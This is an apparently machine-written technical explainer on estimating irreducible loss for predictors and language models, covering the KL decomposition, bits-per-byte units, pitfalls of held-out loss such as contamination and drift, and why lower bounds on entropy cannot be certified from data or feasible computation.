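# Estimating irreducible loss: how close is a predictor to optimal?

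## What is irreducible loss, and why does a predictor's loss not reveal it?

Irreducible loss is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on a given kind of data with given information. It measures the uncertainty in the data. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance will sometimes see a dry day, and even the best possible forecaster would fail to foresee some of those days. The rest of a predictor's loss is its excess loss, which comes from its own errors. Scoring predictions against outcomes gives the sum of the two, but the sum alone does not determine either part.

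The excess is usually the part people care about. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs to know how much improvement is still possible. Some safety arguments also depend on the excess. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's honesty as closeness to an ideal Bayesian prediction.

### The loss identity

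A predictor takes a context $x$, such as the text so far or a patient's test results, and assigns a probability $q(y \mid x)$ to each possible outcome $y$. Its log loss on one case is $-\ln q(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the outcome that occurred. An outcome assigned probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, one assigned 0.5 gives 0.693, and one assigned 0.01 gives 4.605. The average over many cases is the predictor's log loss, also known as its cross-entropy. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

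Suppose that outcomes in context $x$ really occur with probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. A predictor that outputs exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of

$$H(p_x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x),$$

which is the entropy of the outcome in that context. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its average over contexts is the conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid X)$. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the point with an imagined omniscient predictor, which has the true probabilities in hand and still has a loss above zero.

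For a predictor with some other probabilities $q$, adding and subtracting $\ln p$ inside the expected loss splits it in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln q(y \mid x) = H(p_x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth $p_x$ to the prediction $q_x$. It is never negative. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, the sum of $p \ln (q/p)$ is at most the sum of $q - p$, which is at most zero, and equality holds only when $q$ and $p$ agree. So the true probabilities, and no others, minimise expected log loss. Averaging over contexts gives the identity on which everything later depends:

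$$L(q) = H(Y \mid X) + \text{average over } x \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x).$$

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) start from the same equation in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. The first term depends on the data and on the information in the context, and no choice of predictor changes it. The second, the KL term, is the excess loss. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) uses the KL term rather than the log loss to measure error, because the two differ only by a constant and the KL term has a minimum of zero. Scaling researchers usually call the two terms irreducible and reducible loss, the names Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) gave them in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

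The left side of the identity can be estimated from $q$ and a record of outcomes alone, but both terms on the right contain $p$, which nobody observes. A coin's probabilities can be estimated by flipping it many times, but most contexts of interest occur only once. A particular page of prose has one next word on record, and a single outcome gives almost no information about the probabilities behind it.

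### The same loss from a perfect predictor and a poor one

A predictor that always assigns probability 0.7 to "one" has a loss of 0.357 nats on each one and 1.204 nats on each zero. On a long sequence of ones and zeros in which 70% are ones, its average loss is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.3 \times 1.204 = 0.611$ nats, regardless of how the sequence was generated.

Suppose first that the sequence came from independent flips of a coin with bias 0.7. Past flips carry no information about the next one, so the conditional entropy is 0.611 nats, and no predictor can achieve a lower average loss in the long run. A predictor with that loss has zero excess loss.

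Now suppose each position carries a visible label, red or blue, and red always goes with a one and blue with a zero. The conditional entropy given the label is zero, so all of the predictor's loss, which is still 0.611, is excess.

The excess can also fall anywhere between these two extremes. Suppose each position carries one of two labels, and ones have probability 0.9 at the three quarters of positions with the first label and 0.1 at the rest. Then 70% of outcomes are again ones, but the conditional entropy is 0.325 nats and the excess is 0.286 nats. The predictor's record looks the same in all three cases, and the predictor is calibrated in each, since 70% of the outcomes to which it gave 0.7 were ones.

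With coloured labels, somebody would soon reveal the excess loss by building a predictor that used the labels and achieved zero loss. In a realistic case, the "label" may be a complicated function of a long context that nobody has thought to compute. Failing to find a better predictor is then weak evidence that none exists.

### Optimal relative to what?

The irreducible loss depends on what counts as context, because the conditional entropy does. People who call a predictor near-optimal may mean that it is close to any of four targets, and these targets can differ from each other by more than the predictor differs from the nearest one.

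For text, **the true distribution given the whole context** is normally conditioned on everything that came before. $H_n$ is the entropy of the next symbol given the previous $n$ symbols. On a stationary source, meaning one whose statistics do not drift, $H_n$ never increases as $n$ grows, and its limit $H_\infty$ is the entropy rate. Independent coin flips with bias 0.7 have an entropy rate of 0.611 nats per flip. In a sequence that strictly alternates between one and zero, the next symbol is equally likely to be either when no past symbols are known. Knowing one symbol is enough to determine the next, so the entropy rate is zero.

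Even the whole past omits information that would improve prediction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates uncertainty that more information would resolve, such as a missing codebase or a fact in a database, from uncertainty that would remain whatever the predictor was given, such as differences of taste in creative writing. A predictor at its irreducible loss could therefore still improve a good deal if given the right document.

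**The best prediction from a limited context.** A model that reads only the last $n$ tokens (the chunks into which language models divide text) cannot achieve an expected loss below $H_n$, the loss of the best possible prediction from those tokens. Its excess loss over the entropy rate $H_\infty$ is therefore its excess over $H_n$ plus the gap $H_n - H_\infty$, and more training with the same context length can reduce only the first part. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, model the gap as a power law that decreases with $n$. They estimated the exponent from the losses of trained transformers at short context lengths and got about 0.33 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. If the power law holds at longer contexts, an exponent of 0.27 means that each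 doubling of the context removes only about a sixth of the remaining gap.

**The best prediction under a limit on computation.** Here the information is present in the context but extracting it takes too much work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity for this, the predictive conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \text{expected value of } -\log f(Y \mid X),$$

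the lowest expected log loss within a permitted family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. With every predictor permitted it equals the ordinary conditional entropy, and shrinking the family can only raise it or leave it alone. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. An adversary with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and read off the enemy's plans, so in Shannon's sense it is highly informative. To a reader who cannot break the cipher it is worth next to nothing.

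The two floors can be almost as far apart as possible, according to a theorem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from pure noise. The string has a Shannon entropy of only $k$ bits, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the polynomial-time program that minimises its own length plus its expected loss still has a loss of more than $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$ bits on the string, where $\varepsilon$ is a negligible advantage over guessing. If a 256-bit seed is stretched to a million bits, the unbounded optimum is 256 bits for the whole string, and the feasible optimum is close to a million. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which is a standard but unproved conjecture in cryptography. If they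 do, a predictor that outputs one half for every bit is practically unbeatable, yet nearly all of its loss is excess by the definition above, so it is misleading to call that loss "reducible".

**The posterior predictive given finite data.** If a learner has a prior over possible sources and has seen some data, the prediction given by Bayes' rule has the lowest expected loss on average over that prior. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of landing on one, with every value equally likely beforehand. After ten flips with four ones, the posterior predictive probability of a one is $(4+1)/(10+2)$, or 0.417. If the true probability is 0.7, the learner's expected excess loss on the next flip is 0.164 nats, even though the learner has made no mistake. Predicting 0.7 instead would give a lower expected loss on this coin but a higher one on average over the prior.

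*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) makes the distinction exact for networks trained on synthetic datasets to output the posterior predictive directly. When tasks come from the assumed prior, the posterior predictive is the unique minimiser of expected log loss, and any other predictor's extra loss equals its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive. The paper calls this extra loss the amortization error. It defines a separate context error as the extra loss of the exact posterior predictive compared with an oracle that knows each task's true distribution. More training can shrink the amortization error, but only more observations of the task at hand reduce the context error. If real tasks do not follow the prior, further error terms appear, and even a perfect copy of the intended posterior predictive may predict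 poorly.

Bengio and colleagues aim at this last target, so they neither require nor promise a low excess loss over the true distribution. From here on, "irreducible loss" without qualification means the conditional entropy given the context the predictor actually receives, with no limit on computation.

### Units, and why per-token losses mislead

Language-model losses are usually reported in nats per token. A tokenizer divides text into tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and different tokenizers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so per-token losses can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) gives the example of an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens. Its loss is exactly $\ln V$ nats per token on any text, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary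 of 50,000 and 5.5 for one of 256.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, whose tokens average 4.5 bytes, scores 0.64 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 1.6 nats per token, whose tokens average 3 bytes, scores 0.77. The second model predicts the text worse, despite its lower loss per token. In plain English text a byte is nearly always one character, so bits per character can be compared with bits per byte.

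Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute the claim in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that bits per byte is independent of tokenization. Larger vocabularies mean fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token. These effects do not cancel, so among untrained models on English web text, bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of around 24,000. They also prove that no metric can meet three conditions at once: untrained models all score the same, only the true distribution gets the best score, and identical predictions get identical scores. Bits per byte fails the first condition, which seems the right one to give up when estimating excess loss, because uniform probabilities over two different vocabularies are different predictions about the text, and there is no reason for them to be equally far from the truth.

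Expressing losses and floors in the same unit also shows how much a model's excess loss depends on the estimated floor. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334 (roughly 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte). If a model scored 0.40 nats per byte on that text, its excess would be 0.066 at one end of the range and more than twice that, 0.140, at the other, even if its loss were measured exactly.

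## What does held-out loss measure, and how can it mislead?

A model's loss on its own training data can fall below the irreducible loss, because the model can memorize the outcomes. A lookup table of past coin flips has zero loss on those flips but does not help predict new ones. The loss identity holds when a predictor's probabilities do not depend on the outcomes used to score it, but training makes a model's probabilities depend on the outcomes in its training data.

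Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can store. They trained small transformers on strings of tokens drawn uniformly and independently, so they knew the entropy exactly and the models had no general pattern to learn. Any training loss below the entropy had to come from stored data. The amount stored grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most roughly 25 million bits. On a random dataset containing twice that many bits, its training loss could therefore fall to about half the entropy, while its expected loss on fresh strings could not fall below the entropy.

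For large language models, the average effect of memorization should be tiny. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, storing text that occurs only once could lower the average training loss by at most 0.002 bits per token. But a model may use much of its storage for passages that recur, and if the test set is among them, the test loss can fall substantially.

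Held-out loss is meant to avoid this. If the predictor is fixed and the held-out cases are fresh ones from the same source, the loss identity applies again. Held-out loss is then an unbiased estimate of the predictor's true cross-entropy and, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the irreducible loss.

### Sampling error

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a guarantee for the size of the sampling error. If a model's loss on any one case lies between 0 and $F_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average over $N$ independent cases lies within

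$$F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true loss. With $F_{\max} = 15$ nats, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.20 nats. This is a worst case. The ordinary standard error, which is the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt{N}$, is much smaller when losses near the maximum are rare.

Both formulas require independent cases, but tokens from one document are not independent, because some documents, such as legal boilerplate, are easier to predict throughout than others, such as poetry. Suppose a test set has 96 documents with 960 scored tokens each. Suppose also that token losses vary within a document with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, and that the documents' underlying averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. Treating the 92,160 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.008 nats per token. But the measured average for one document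 has a variance of $0.4^2 + 2.5^2/960 = 0.167$, so the correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.167/96} = 0.042$, five times as large. Adding documents would reduce this error, but lengthening them would barely help, since even infinitely long documents would leave an error of 0.041.

At 4.7 bytes per token, 0.042 nats per token is about 0.009 nats per byte, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.017 nats per byte either way. This is small compared with the loss of any current model, but it can be large compared with the model's excess over the irreducible loss.

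### Gaps between models, and a cap on the floor

Comparisons escape the problem of the unknown floor. For two predictors $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the same text,

$$L(q_1) - L(q_2) = \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_{1,x}) - \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_{2,x}),$$

because both losses contain the same irreducible term and it cancels. The gap in held-out loss therefore estimates how much closer one model is to the truth than the other, even though neither distance is known.

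On a sample of web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured losses of 0.3337 nats per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and 0.3402 for Kimi-K2-Base, two large open-weight models. DeepSeek is therefore 0.0065 nats per byte closer to the irreducible loss, wherever that floor lies. The relative size of the improvement depends on the floor, which these measurements don't determine. If the floor is 0.260, the low end of the range they used, DeepSeek's excess loss above it is 8% smaller than Kimi's. If the floor is 0.317, their central estimate, the excess is 28% smaller.

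Pairing also removes much of the sampling error, since a hard document is usually hard for both models. On the same text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the pooled predictions of two models with 371 million parameters each against one model with 759 million, trained on the same amount of data. The pool's loss was lower by 0.0056 nats per byte, with a 95% interval of 0.0035 to 0.0077 from resampling groups of four documents. If the spread in the worked example is about right, each loss on its own is uncertain by several times that difference.

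The lowest loss that any model has achieved on a text is an upper bound on the irreducible loss for that text. For the August 2026 text, this bound is DeepSeek's 0.3337 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a range for the irreducible loss that reached 0.352, then used the bound to cut off the top of the range. The bound depends on the kind of text. On C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, their lowest measured loss was 0.417, from GLM-4.5-Base. A better model could lower either bound, and neither shows how far below it the irreducible loss lies. Each bound also has the sampling error of the loss it comes from, and is reliable only if the model had not seen the text.

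### What makes a held-out loss too low

**Contamination.** Held-out loss misleads most directly when the test set appears in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to web text and trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on the result. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the solutions, consisting of a constant plus a term that falls as training compute increases.

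With no copies in the training data, the fitted constant was 3.594 nats per token. Taken literally, this is the loss that infinite compute on clean data would reach, yet almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower loss. For the largest model, one copy amounts to about one training token in 5,000. With 316 copies, the fitted constant was 0.035.

The 3.594 is an extrapolation from five small models trained on general web text. A good mathematical model would surely do better without having seen the answers, so the figure should not be taken as the irreducible loss of the solutions. A loss of 0.035 means near-verbatim recall, and it is hard to believe that competition solutions have so little entropy. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models solved almost none of them, however many copies of the originals they had trained on.

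It also took far fewer copies to lower the loss than to raise the score. Up to about ten copies, the share of problems solved stayed near its uncontaminated level, so a check for suspiciously good answers would have missed a leak that had already lowered the loss. When contaminated models trained for longer on fresh text, their test loss rose again, and larger models lost the advantage after fewer additional fresh tokens per parameter. One stray copy in a modern training run of many trillions of tokens may therefore matter much less than it did here, though popular benchmarks usually have more than one copy online.

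Near-duplicate web pages can leak test documents into the training data even if nobody copies the test set. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found near-copies in the training data for 4.6% of validation examples in C4 and 14.4% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. It also compared published models on validation examples with and without such copies. For Transformer-XL on a news benchmark, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 10.1 on duplicated examples, 23.6 on unique ones and 21.8 on the whole set, so the official loss was 0.08 nats per token lower than the loss on unique examples. For GROVER-XL, a news model, the difference was 0.03 nats per token.

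Not all of this is memorisation. Much duplicated text consists of templates in which only a name or a date changes, and such text is easy even for a model that has never seen it. *D4* (2023), a paper on selecting training data, likewise found that in validation sets taken from web crawls, the examples closest to the training data had the lowest perplexity. But in the deduplication study, models trained on deduplicated data did clearly worse on the duplicated examples than a model trained on the original data, so some of the advantage came from the copies. Removing duplicates from a test set fixes the leak, but the remaining text is harder and its irreducible loss is probably higher.

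The guarantee from McAllester and Stratos applies to a model chosen without looking at the test data. If a developer scores many models on the same test set and reports the best, the reported score is partly luck. For example, if 100 equally good models have independent errors of 0.001 nats per byte, the best score will look about 0.0025 better than it should. In practice, models tested on the same text share much of their error, which makes the effect smaller.

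For a list of models fixed in advance, a correction that covers 1,000 models at once instead of one widens the 95% margin by only about 70%, because the number of models enters through a logarithm. But if each new model depends on earlier scores, the correction must cover every model the developer might have reached. McAllester and Stratos give a bound that holds for all parameter settings simultaneously, for a model with slight random noise added to its parameters, so it remains valid even if the model was trained on the sample. However, the bound is loose. In their worked version, it multiplies the measured loss by 10/9 however large the sample is, and adds a penalty that grows with the squared size of the parameters. At a loss of 0.334 nats per byte, the factor alone adds 0.037.

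A sample can also miss the rare cases on which a model does worst. McAllester and Stratos show that if an event has probability at most $1/N$, a sample of $N$ cases contains no instance of it at least a quarter of the time. The relevant sample size is again the number of documents. If a kind of document makes up 1% of the text, a random sample of 96 documents has a 38% chance ($0.99^{96}$) of containing none. If the model's loss on such documents is 1 nat per byte above its usual loss, a sample without them understates the true average by 0.01 nats per byte, which is more than the gap between DeepSeek and Kimi.

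If the loss on a single case has no limit, held-out loss can differ from expected loss by any amount. A model that assigns probability zero to something that can happen has an infinite expected loss, but a finite test may not include that case. A developer can prevent this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. Giving it a weight of 0.1% over the 256 possible byte values adds at most 0.001 nats per byte to the loss and keeps the loss on any byte below 12.5 nats.

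### Drift between training and test

Researchers usually make a held-out set by splitting a collection at random, so the test text comes from the same years as the training text, but people use the model later. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how the passage of time affects the loss. For each of three web collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested it on text from every year.

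They report $L(s,t) - L(t,t)$, the loss on year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, minus the loss of the model trained on year $t$. Both models are tested on the same text, so the irreducible loss cancels, leaving a difference of KL divergences. This difference grew smoothly with the distance between the years in all three collections. It was also larger when models predicted text from after their training year than when they predicted earlier text. Changes in the crawl account for some of the drift. In 2017 Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled.

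Drift can also reverse a comparison between models. Thomas and colleagues trained models either on all the text up to a given year or on only the last five years of it, then compared their losses on the following year's text. Loss on the most recent year's text correctly predicted the better model in 97% of cases. On FineWeb, a large web collection, loss on five-year-old text did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. On biomedical papers and scientific preprints, the age of the test text made little difference.

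The irreducible loss itself may also change over time. Over the years that Thomas and colleagues studied, documents became longer and a standard compression program shrank them more, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that web text has become more predictable. An estimate from 2019 text may therefore not apply to 2026 text. A model's expected loss on unfamiliar text still can't fall below that text's irreducible loss, so the upper bound remains valid despite this drift. Leakage does invalidate it, so text that is too new is safer for estimating an upper bound than text that is too old.

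### A test set from August 2026

Text newer than a model's training data is hard to identify. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tries to detect where training data end, found that the cutoff often differs considerably from the release date and that many models have several partial cutoffs. It also cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that recent Common Crawl releases contain much outdated text. But training data can't be newer than the model's release, so pages written after that date should be new to the model.

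Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built their test set on this principle. They started from the August 2026 release of Common Crawl and kept pages that contained a date between June and August. They then applied cleaning rules like C4's to keep long English prose. They took one document from each of a set of web domains that also appear in C4, to keep the mix of publishers similar. After a fixed shuffle, they cut 96 segments of about a thousand tokens each.

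A mention of July 2026 does not guarantee that a page's text is new to the model. The page may have been online for years, and even a new article may quote old ones or carry boilerplate that the model has seen thousands of times. A difference in loss between this text and C4 also does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

Their measurements support the warning. All five large models that they tested on both texts had higher losses on C4 than on the new August text, by 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte, although memorising much of C4 might be expected to make losses lower there. The August sample is apparently easier, and that difference hides whatever effect memorisation has. Comparing the gaps between models doesn't reveal the effect either. GLM-4.5-Base beat Qwen2.5-72B by 0.062 on C4 and by 0.043 on the August text. GLM may remember more of C4, or easier text may leave less room for models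 to differ.

### Short windows and different tokenizers

Loss also depends on how much text the model could read before each prediction. In the August test, models read at most 1,024 tokens of a segment, and the first 64 served only as context, so each scored token had between 64 and 1,023 tokens before it. The resulting loss is still an upper bound on the entropy given a longer context, but a looser one. Measuring the effect of context alone requires scoring the same target tokens at every context length. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this in another experiment, recomputing every shortened context from scratch so that the model retained no information from the discarded text.

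The ranking of models can change with the setting. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed reference losses for their own small byte-level models, which read up to 512 bytes of educational web text. On that text, with the same 512-byte limit, Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682, the reverse of their order on the August text. The window alone may not explain the reversal, because the text also differed.

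Tokenizers can also affect the comparison. A limit of 1,024 tokens covers more text for a model with longer tokens, so two models given the same segment may not be scored on the same bytes. On the August test, the Pythia models were scored on 432,878 bytes and the Qwen models on 429,055. The irreducible loss cancels exactly from the difference between two models' losses only when both are scored on the same text. If the extra 0.9% were harder or easier to predict than the rest by 0.1 nats per byte, the difference would shift by about 0.0009 nats per byte, which matters only when the models' losses are very close.

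Most tokenizers can encode the same text in several ways, but the usual evaluation counts the probability of only one encoding. The model's total probability for the text is at least as high, so the reported loss is slightly too high but is still an upper bound.

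## Why can the entropy of a source be bounded from above but not from below?

A model's held-out loss gives an upper bound on the irreducible loss. Showing that the model is close to optimal requires a lower bound. If a model's loss is 0.334 nats per byte and the irreducible loss is at least 0.30, the model's excess loss is at most 0.034. Without a lower bound, the excess could be anything up to 0.334.

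One good predictor is enough to establish an upper bound, but a lower bound is a claim about every possible predictor, including those nobody has built. Without assumptions about the source, data can support only very small lower bounds, for both statistical and computational reasons.

### What a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any procedure that takes $N$ independent draws from a source and returns a lower bound on its entropy. The bound must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every source. The procedure can use only the pattern of repeats in the sample, meaning how many items occurred once, how many occurred twice and so on. This restriction seems fair because renaming the items does not change the entropy.

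Their Theorem 4.1 says that for $N \ge 50$ and any $k \ge 2$, the returned number $B$ satisfies

$$B \le \ln(2kN^2)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta - 1.01/k$. This holds for every source, even one whose true entropy is a thousand times larger.

The proof pairs the real source with a second, low-entropy source whose samples look the same. If the real source has fewer than $2kN^2$ possible items, its entropy is already below $\ln(2kN^2)$ and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the proof ranks the items from most to least probable. The second source gives the top $kN^2$ items the same probabilities as the real source does. It spreads the total probability of all the other items, the tail, evenly over only the next $kN^2$ items. A source with $M$ possible items has entropy at most $\ln M$, so the second source's entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$.

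Because the tail has the same total probability in both sources, we can pair their draws so that each pair contains either the same top item twice or two tail items, which may differ. The two samples then have the same pattern of repeats unless some tail item appears twice in one of them.

A birthday calculation bounds the chance that a tail item repeats. No tail item has probability above $1/(kN^2)$ in either source, so two given draws yield the same tail item with probability at most $1/(kN^2)$. A sample has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of draws, so a tail item repeats with probability less than $1/(2k)$. Counting both samples, the patterns differ with probability less than $1/k$. (McAllester and Stratos calculate this slightly differently, which gives their 1.01.) On the low-entropy source, the procedure must return at most $\ln(2kN^2)$, except with probability $\delta$. The real source nearly always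 produces the same pattern, so the procedure then returns the same number.

With a billion documents and $k = 100$, the limit is $\ln(2 \times 10^{20})$, or 46.7 nats per document. For documents of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.05 nats per token, or about 0.01 nats per byte at 4.7 bytes per token. The lowest loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on their August 2026 text was more than thirty times higher. A thousand times as many documents would raise the limit by only 13.8 nats per document. Certifying 0.260 nats per byte, the low end of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the irreducible loss, would take about $10^{264}$ documents.

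A variant of the argument shows that reading the documents, instead of just counting repeats, does not help an estimator. Suppose we draw $kN^2$ documents from the real source, put them on a list, and define a new source that picks entries from the list at random. The new source's entropy is at most $\ln(kN^2)$. As long as $N$ picks never hit the same entry twice, they have exactly the same distribution as $N$ draws from the real source. The probability of a repeat is below $1/(2k)$, so the limit is essentially the same as before. We reject the idea that people write by picking from a list of $10^{20}$ finished documents because of what we know about how people write, and that knowledge does not come from the sample.

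The limit is even lower for prediction from a context. Suppose no context occurs twice in the data, as is normal for contexts of a thousand tokens. We could make a table with one outcome for every context, drawing each outcome once from its true probabilities. A source that always follows this table has a conditional entropy of zero, but its data have the same distribution as the real data until a context repeats. A lower bound that is valid for every source must therefore be zero, except with a small probability. The coloured labels in the opening example were a simple table of this kind.

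McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to proofs that superintelligence does not exist, since a model far better than current ones might greatly reduce the loss. They are not surprised that such proofs are infeasible.

These results rule out guarantees, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested this on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. They estimated it as the difference between the losses of two fitted models, using pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information they could calculate. When the true value was 106.3 nats, their estimate was 104.2. Contrastive predictive coding, which gives a lower bound, returned 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128, the number of samples used at each training step.

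The fitted models did well because their form was correct or close to correct, and nobody can check whether that holds for text. The method can also overestimate or underestimate. It estimated the mutual information for pairs of unrelated news articles at −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

Outcomes on a continuous scale, such as temperatures, pose a similar problem. Their differential entropy, which uses probability densities in place of probabilities, has no lower limit. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, prove that for any estimator and any margin of error, there is a source for which the estimator's error almost always exceeds that margin. Their construction takes an ordinary source and, with a probability far below $1/N$ for a sample of size $N$, replaces its output with a draw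 from a component of extreme entropy. The sample will probably contain no such draw, but the component can shift the entropy by any amount. This is true even if all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, because a density concentrated on a narrow enough interval has an arbitrarily low differential entropy.

### What a feasible computation can find

The sources in these proofs are contrived, and the huge lists or tables they use have no short description. But lower bounds remain out of reach even if we consider only sources that a short, fast program can generate, because those programs include pseudorandom generators.

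The output of such a generator passes every efficient test for noise, although it has no more entropy than its short random seed. Finzi and colleagues give the practical example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. They also cite Yao's 1982 result that output passes every efficient test if and only if no efficient predictor, given all the earlier bits, can guess the next one with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

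It follows that no efficient procedure can certify high entropy, even for a source that has it. Suppose an efficient procedure returned only valid lower bounds, and returned more than 256 bits for a string of a million fair coin flips. Given a million-bit string from a generator with a 256-bit seed, it would have to return 256 or less. It could then efficiently distinguish the generator from coin flips, which we assumed is impossible. So the procedure can never certify more than 256 bits for the coin flips, whose true entropy is a million bits. Using many strings from independent seeds does not help, as long as the total amount of data is feasible to process.

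The argument assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible share of random inputs. They can exist only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect this assumption, because the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, also explains that the algorithm applies to the logic problem $k$-SAT but not to NP problems in general. However, particular candidates for one-way functions can fail. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses a new quantum algorithm for structured-lattice problems that cryptographers had expected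 to resist quantum computers.

Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained language models on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the answer, so the irreducible loss is zero under every rule. Under rule 15, the models quickly reached the optimum. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling as they used more compute, but under rule 30 it did not fall. All of the loss under rule 30 was excess, but someone who saw only its flat curve might conclude that the models had reached the floor.

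In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid $h$ of the starting cells from the model. The irreducible loss was $h$ bits for the whole final row. The models reached this loss, but the compute required grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if they were trying all $2^h$ settings of the hidden cells. A loss curve that has stopped falling may therefore start to fall again with enough compute.

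Comparing losses can sometimes show that one contains excess, even when the floor is unknown. The total entropy of a pair of strings is the same whichever string comes first. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a starting row and then the row that rule 30 produces from it after eight steps, the loss reached the entropy. When the later row came first, the loss stayed above it. Language models also compress English better from left to right than in reverse, so the additional loss of the backward models must be excess. This difference is a lower bound on the backward models' excess, but it does not show how much excess remains in the forward models.

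### The parallel in Kolmogorov complexity

A similar asymmetry exists for individual strings, with no probabilities involved. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound, so the length of a compressed file plus the length of its decompression program is an upper bound for the original file. Lower bounds are much harder to obtain. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, every formal system has a constant $L$ such that it cannot prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds $L$.

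Suppose a system that proves only true statements could prove, for every $L$, that some string has complexity above $L$. We could then write a program that searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above $L$, and prints that string. The program contains only the rules of the system and the number $L$, which takes about $\log_2 L$ bits to write down, so for large enough $L$ the whole program is shorter than $L$ bits. But the proof shows that no program that short can print the string, which is a contradiction.

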